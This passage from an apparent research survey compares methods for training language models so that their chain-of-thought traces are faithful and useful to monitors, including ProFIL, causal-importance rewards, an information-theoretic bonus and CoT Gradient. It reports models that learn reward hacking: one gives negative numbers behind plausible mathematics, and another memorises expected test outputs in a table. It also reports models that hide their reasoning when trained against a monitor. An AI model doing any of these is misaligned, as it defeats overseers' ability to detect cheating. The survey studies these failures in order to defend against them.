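ProFIL has the same weakness in a milder form, because its labels depend on the correct answer, which the model doesn't know. The labels would treat all of DeepSeek-R1's rechecking in the apples problem as theater, although it would have been valuable if the first result had been wrong. With ProFIL, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.8% to 83.0%, but the number of LiveCodeBench problems solved in the final test fell from 28 to 24 out of 131, although the best score during training was higher. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference of four problems may be due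 to chance.

### Rewarding informative traces

Training can also add a bonus for how much a trace contributes to the answer. Yu and colleagues, whose puzzle experiments showed that answer-only rewards can make traces less sufficient, also measured causal importance. They cut each trace at many points and compared the probability of the model's final answer at each cut with its probability after the full trace. After RLVR, causal importance was close to zero on 18 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency ended up low, a model trained to answer without any trace did about as well.

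Adding either measure to the reward raised both and left accuracy about the same. Each model therefore improved on a measure it had not trained on, which is a useful check. Rewarding sufficiency could have taught the model to copy the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version of the measure that first removes restatements of the question, and that score rose too.

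Fine-tuning on a few expert traces before reinforcement learning also worked. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on o3-mini traces with the answers removed. With 64 traces, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, the share of sufficient traces ended at about 65% instead of less than 10%, and accuracy also ended higher.

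Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a trace for being informative about the output that follows it. For an attempt with trace $z$ and output $o$, in a group of $K$ attempts at the same problem $x$, the bonus depends on

$$\hat I = \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z) - \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z_k).$$

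If the output has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.3 on average over the group's traces, the value is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it has probability 0.9 after every trace, the value is 0, because the choice of trace makes no difference to the output's probability. The value estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing one helps predict the other once the prompt is known. Computing it requires no labels or second model.

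Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace can help a monitor only if this mutual information is above zero. They also prove that this is not enough, because the information may be unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect. Even relevant information may take a form that the monitor can't interpret. The bonus is zero for sixteen sound traces that all lead to the right answer, just as it is for sixteen traces that the model ignored, so it acts mainly on problems where the attempts disagree.

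They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using hard mathematics problems and a reward deliberately flawed to accept any negative number as correct. A monitor read the traces for signs of cheating, and the model received a bonus for satisfying the monitor. Without the bonus, the model learned to write genuine-looking mathematics and then give a negative number. The bonus reduced cheating and made the traces show more of the cheating that remained.

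### When only the appearance improves

The run without the bonus illustrates the main objection to all training on traces, which is that it can make a trace look better without changing the underlying process. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that training against a trace monitor can lead a model to obscure its reasoning. Google's small training run for Gemini 4 Argon, in which unmentioned reward hacks tripled, is consistent with that finding.

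The newer methods address this objection in different ways. Hase and Potts compare the trace with what the model does when the hint is missing, so a trace that hides a hint's influence loses reward however good it looks. This protects only against influences that someone thought to include. Parekh and Goyal freeze their probe and the network it reads, so the model can't fool the probe by changing its own internal activity, although it might still find wording that the probe misreads. When they labelled new programming traces by forced answers, the old probe still separated the two kinds perfectly. Anwar and colleagues don't reward a trace for how it looks to a reader, but their bonus also doesn't require the trace to be readable.

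Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, change the update rather than the reward. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, updates the weights using only the network's calculations at the positions of the trace. Calculations at the answer's positions no longer contribute directly to the update, which should block much of the learning that let the loan model in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* decide without its trace.

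Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to repair programs, rewarding it for passing tests it could see. The model learned to pass nearly all of these tests by storing the expected results in a table, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. Its reasoning traces almost never revealed the table after ordinary reinforcement learning. They revealed it much more often with CoT Gradient, but the model continued to cheat.

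They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without any hints, and added wrong hints only in testing. It was as accurate as the ordinary model when there was no hint, and it followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed one, the hint appeared in its trace about 90% of the time. For the ordinary model, that rate fell during training.

A model could mention a hint in its trace without using the trace to reach its answer. To test for this, Jia and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model an arithmetic task, changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace, and measured which change affected the answer more. During ordinary training, the prompt's effect grew increasingly dominant over the trace's. With CoT Gradient, the trace affected the answer at least about as much as the prompt did.

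| Method | Model size | What training uses | Check on something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithRL | 0.6–1.7B | a checker's verdict on each sentence | a different judge of the same property |
| LIFT | 4–8B | altered steps with new continuations | altered steps with the rest fixed; truncation |
| CASE | 7–8B | answers after altered traces and questions | traces replaced by dots; truncation |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | up to 235B | predictions of the answer without a hint | new hints and datasets, but the same kind of score |
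| ProFIL | 7–8B | a frozen probe | two outside judges; new forced answers |
| Yu and colleagues | 3B | causal importance or sufficiency | the other measure; stricter sufficiency |
| Anwar and colleagues | 7B | information about the output | a monitor's accuracy |
| Jia and colleagues | 1–12B | the ordinary reward, with a restricted update | hints absent from training; changes to the hint in the trace |

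The best evidence that training changed the reasoning process itself comes from small models, in tests that alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. Counterfactual Simulation Training (Hase and Potts) uses the largest models, but its main results show only that a reader can predict their behaviour better. A model could become more predictable by accurately mentioning the hint in its trace while still not using the steps it writes. Inserting errors into these models' traces would help show whether they use those steps. The test should count errors that a model silently accepts separately from those it openly corrects, because a model that followed every false step would look perfectly faithful but be less reliable.
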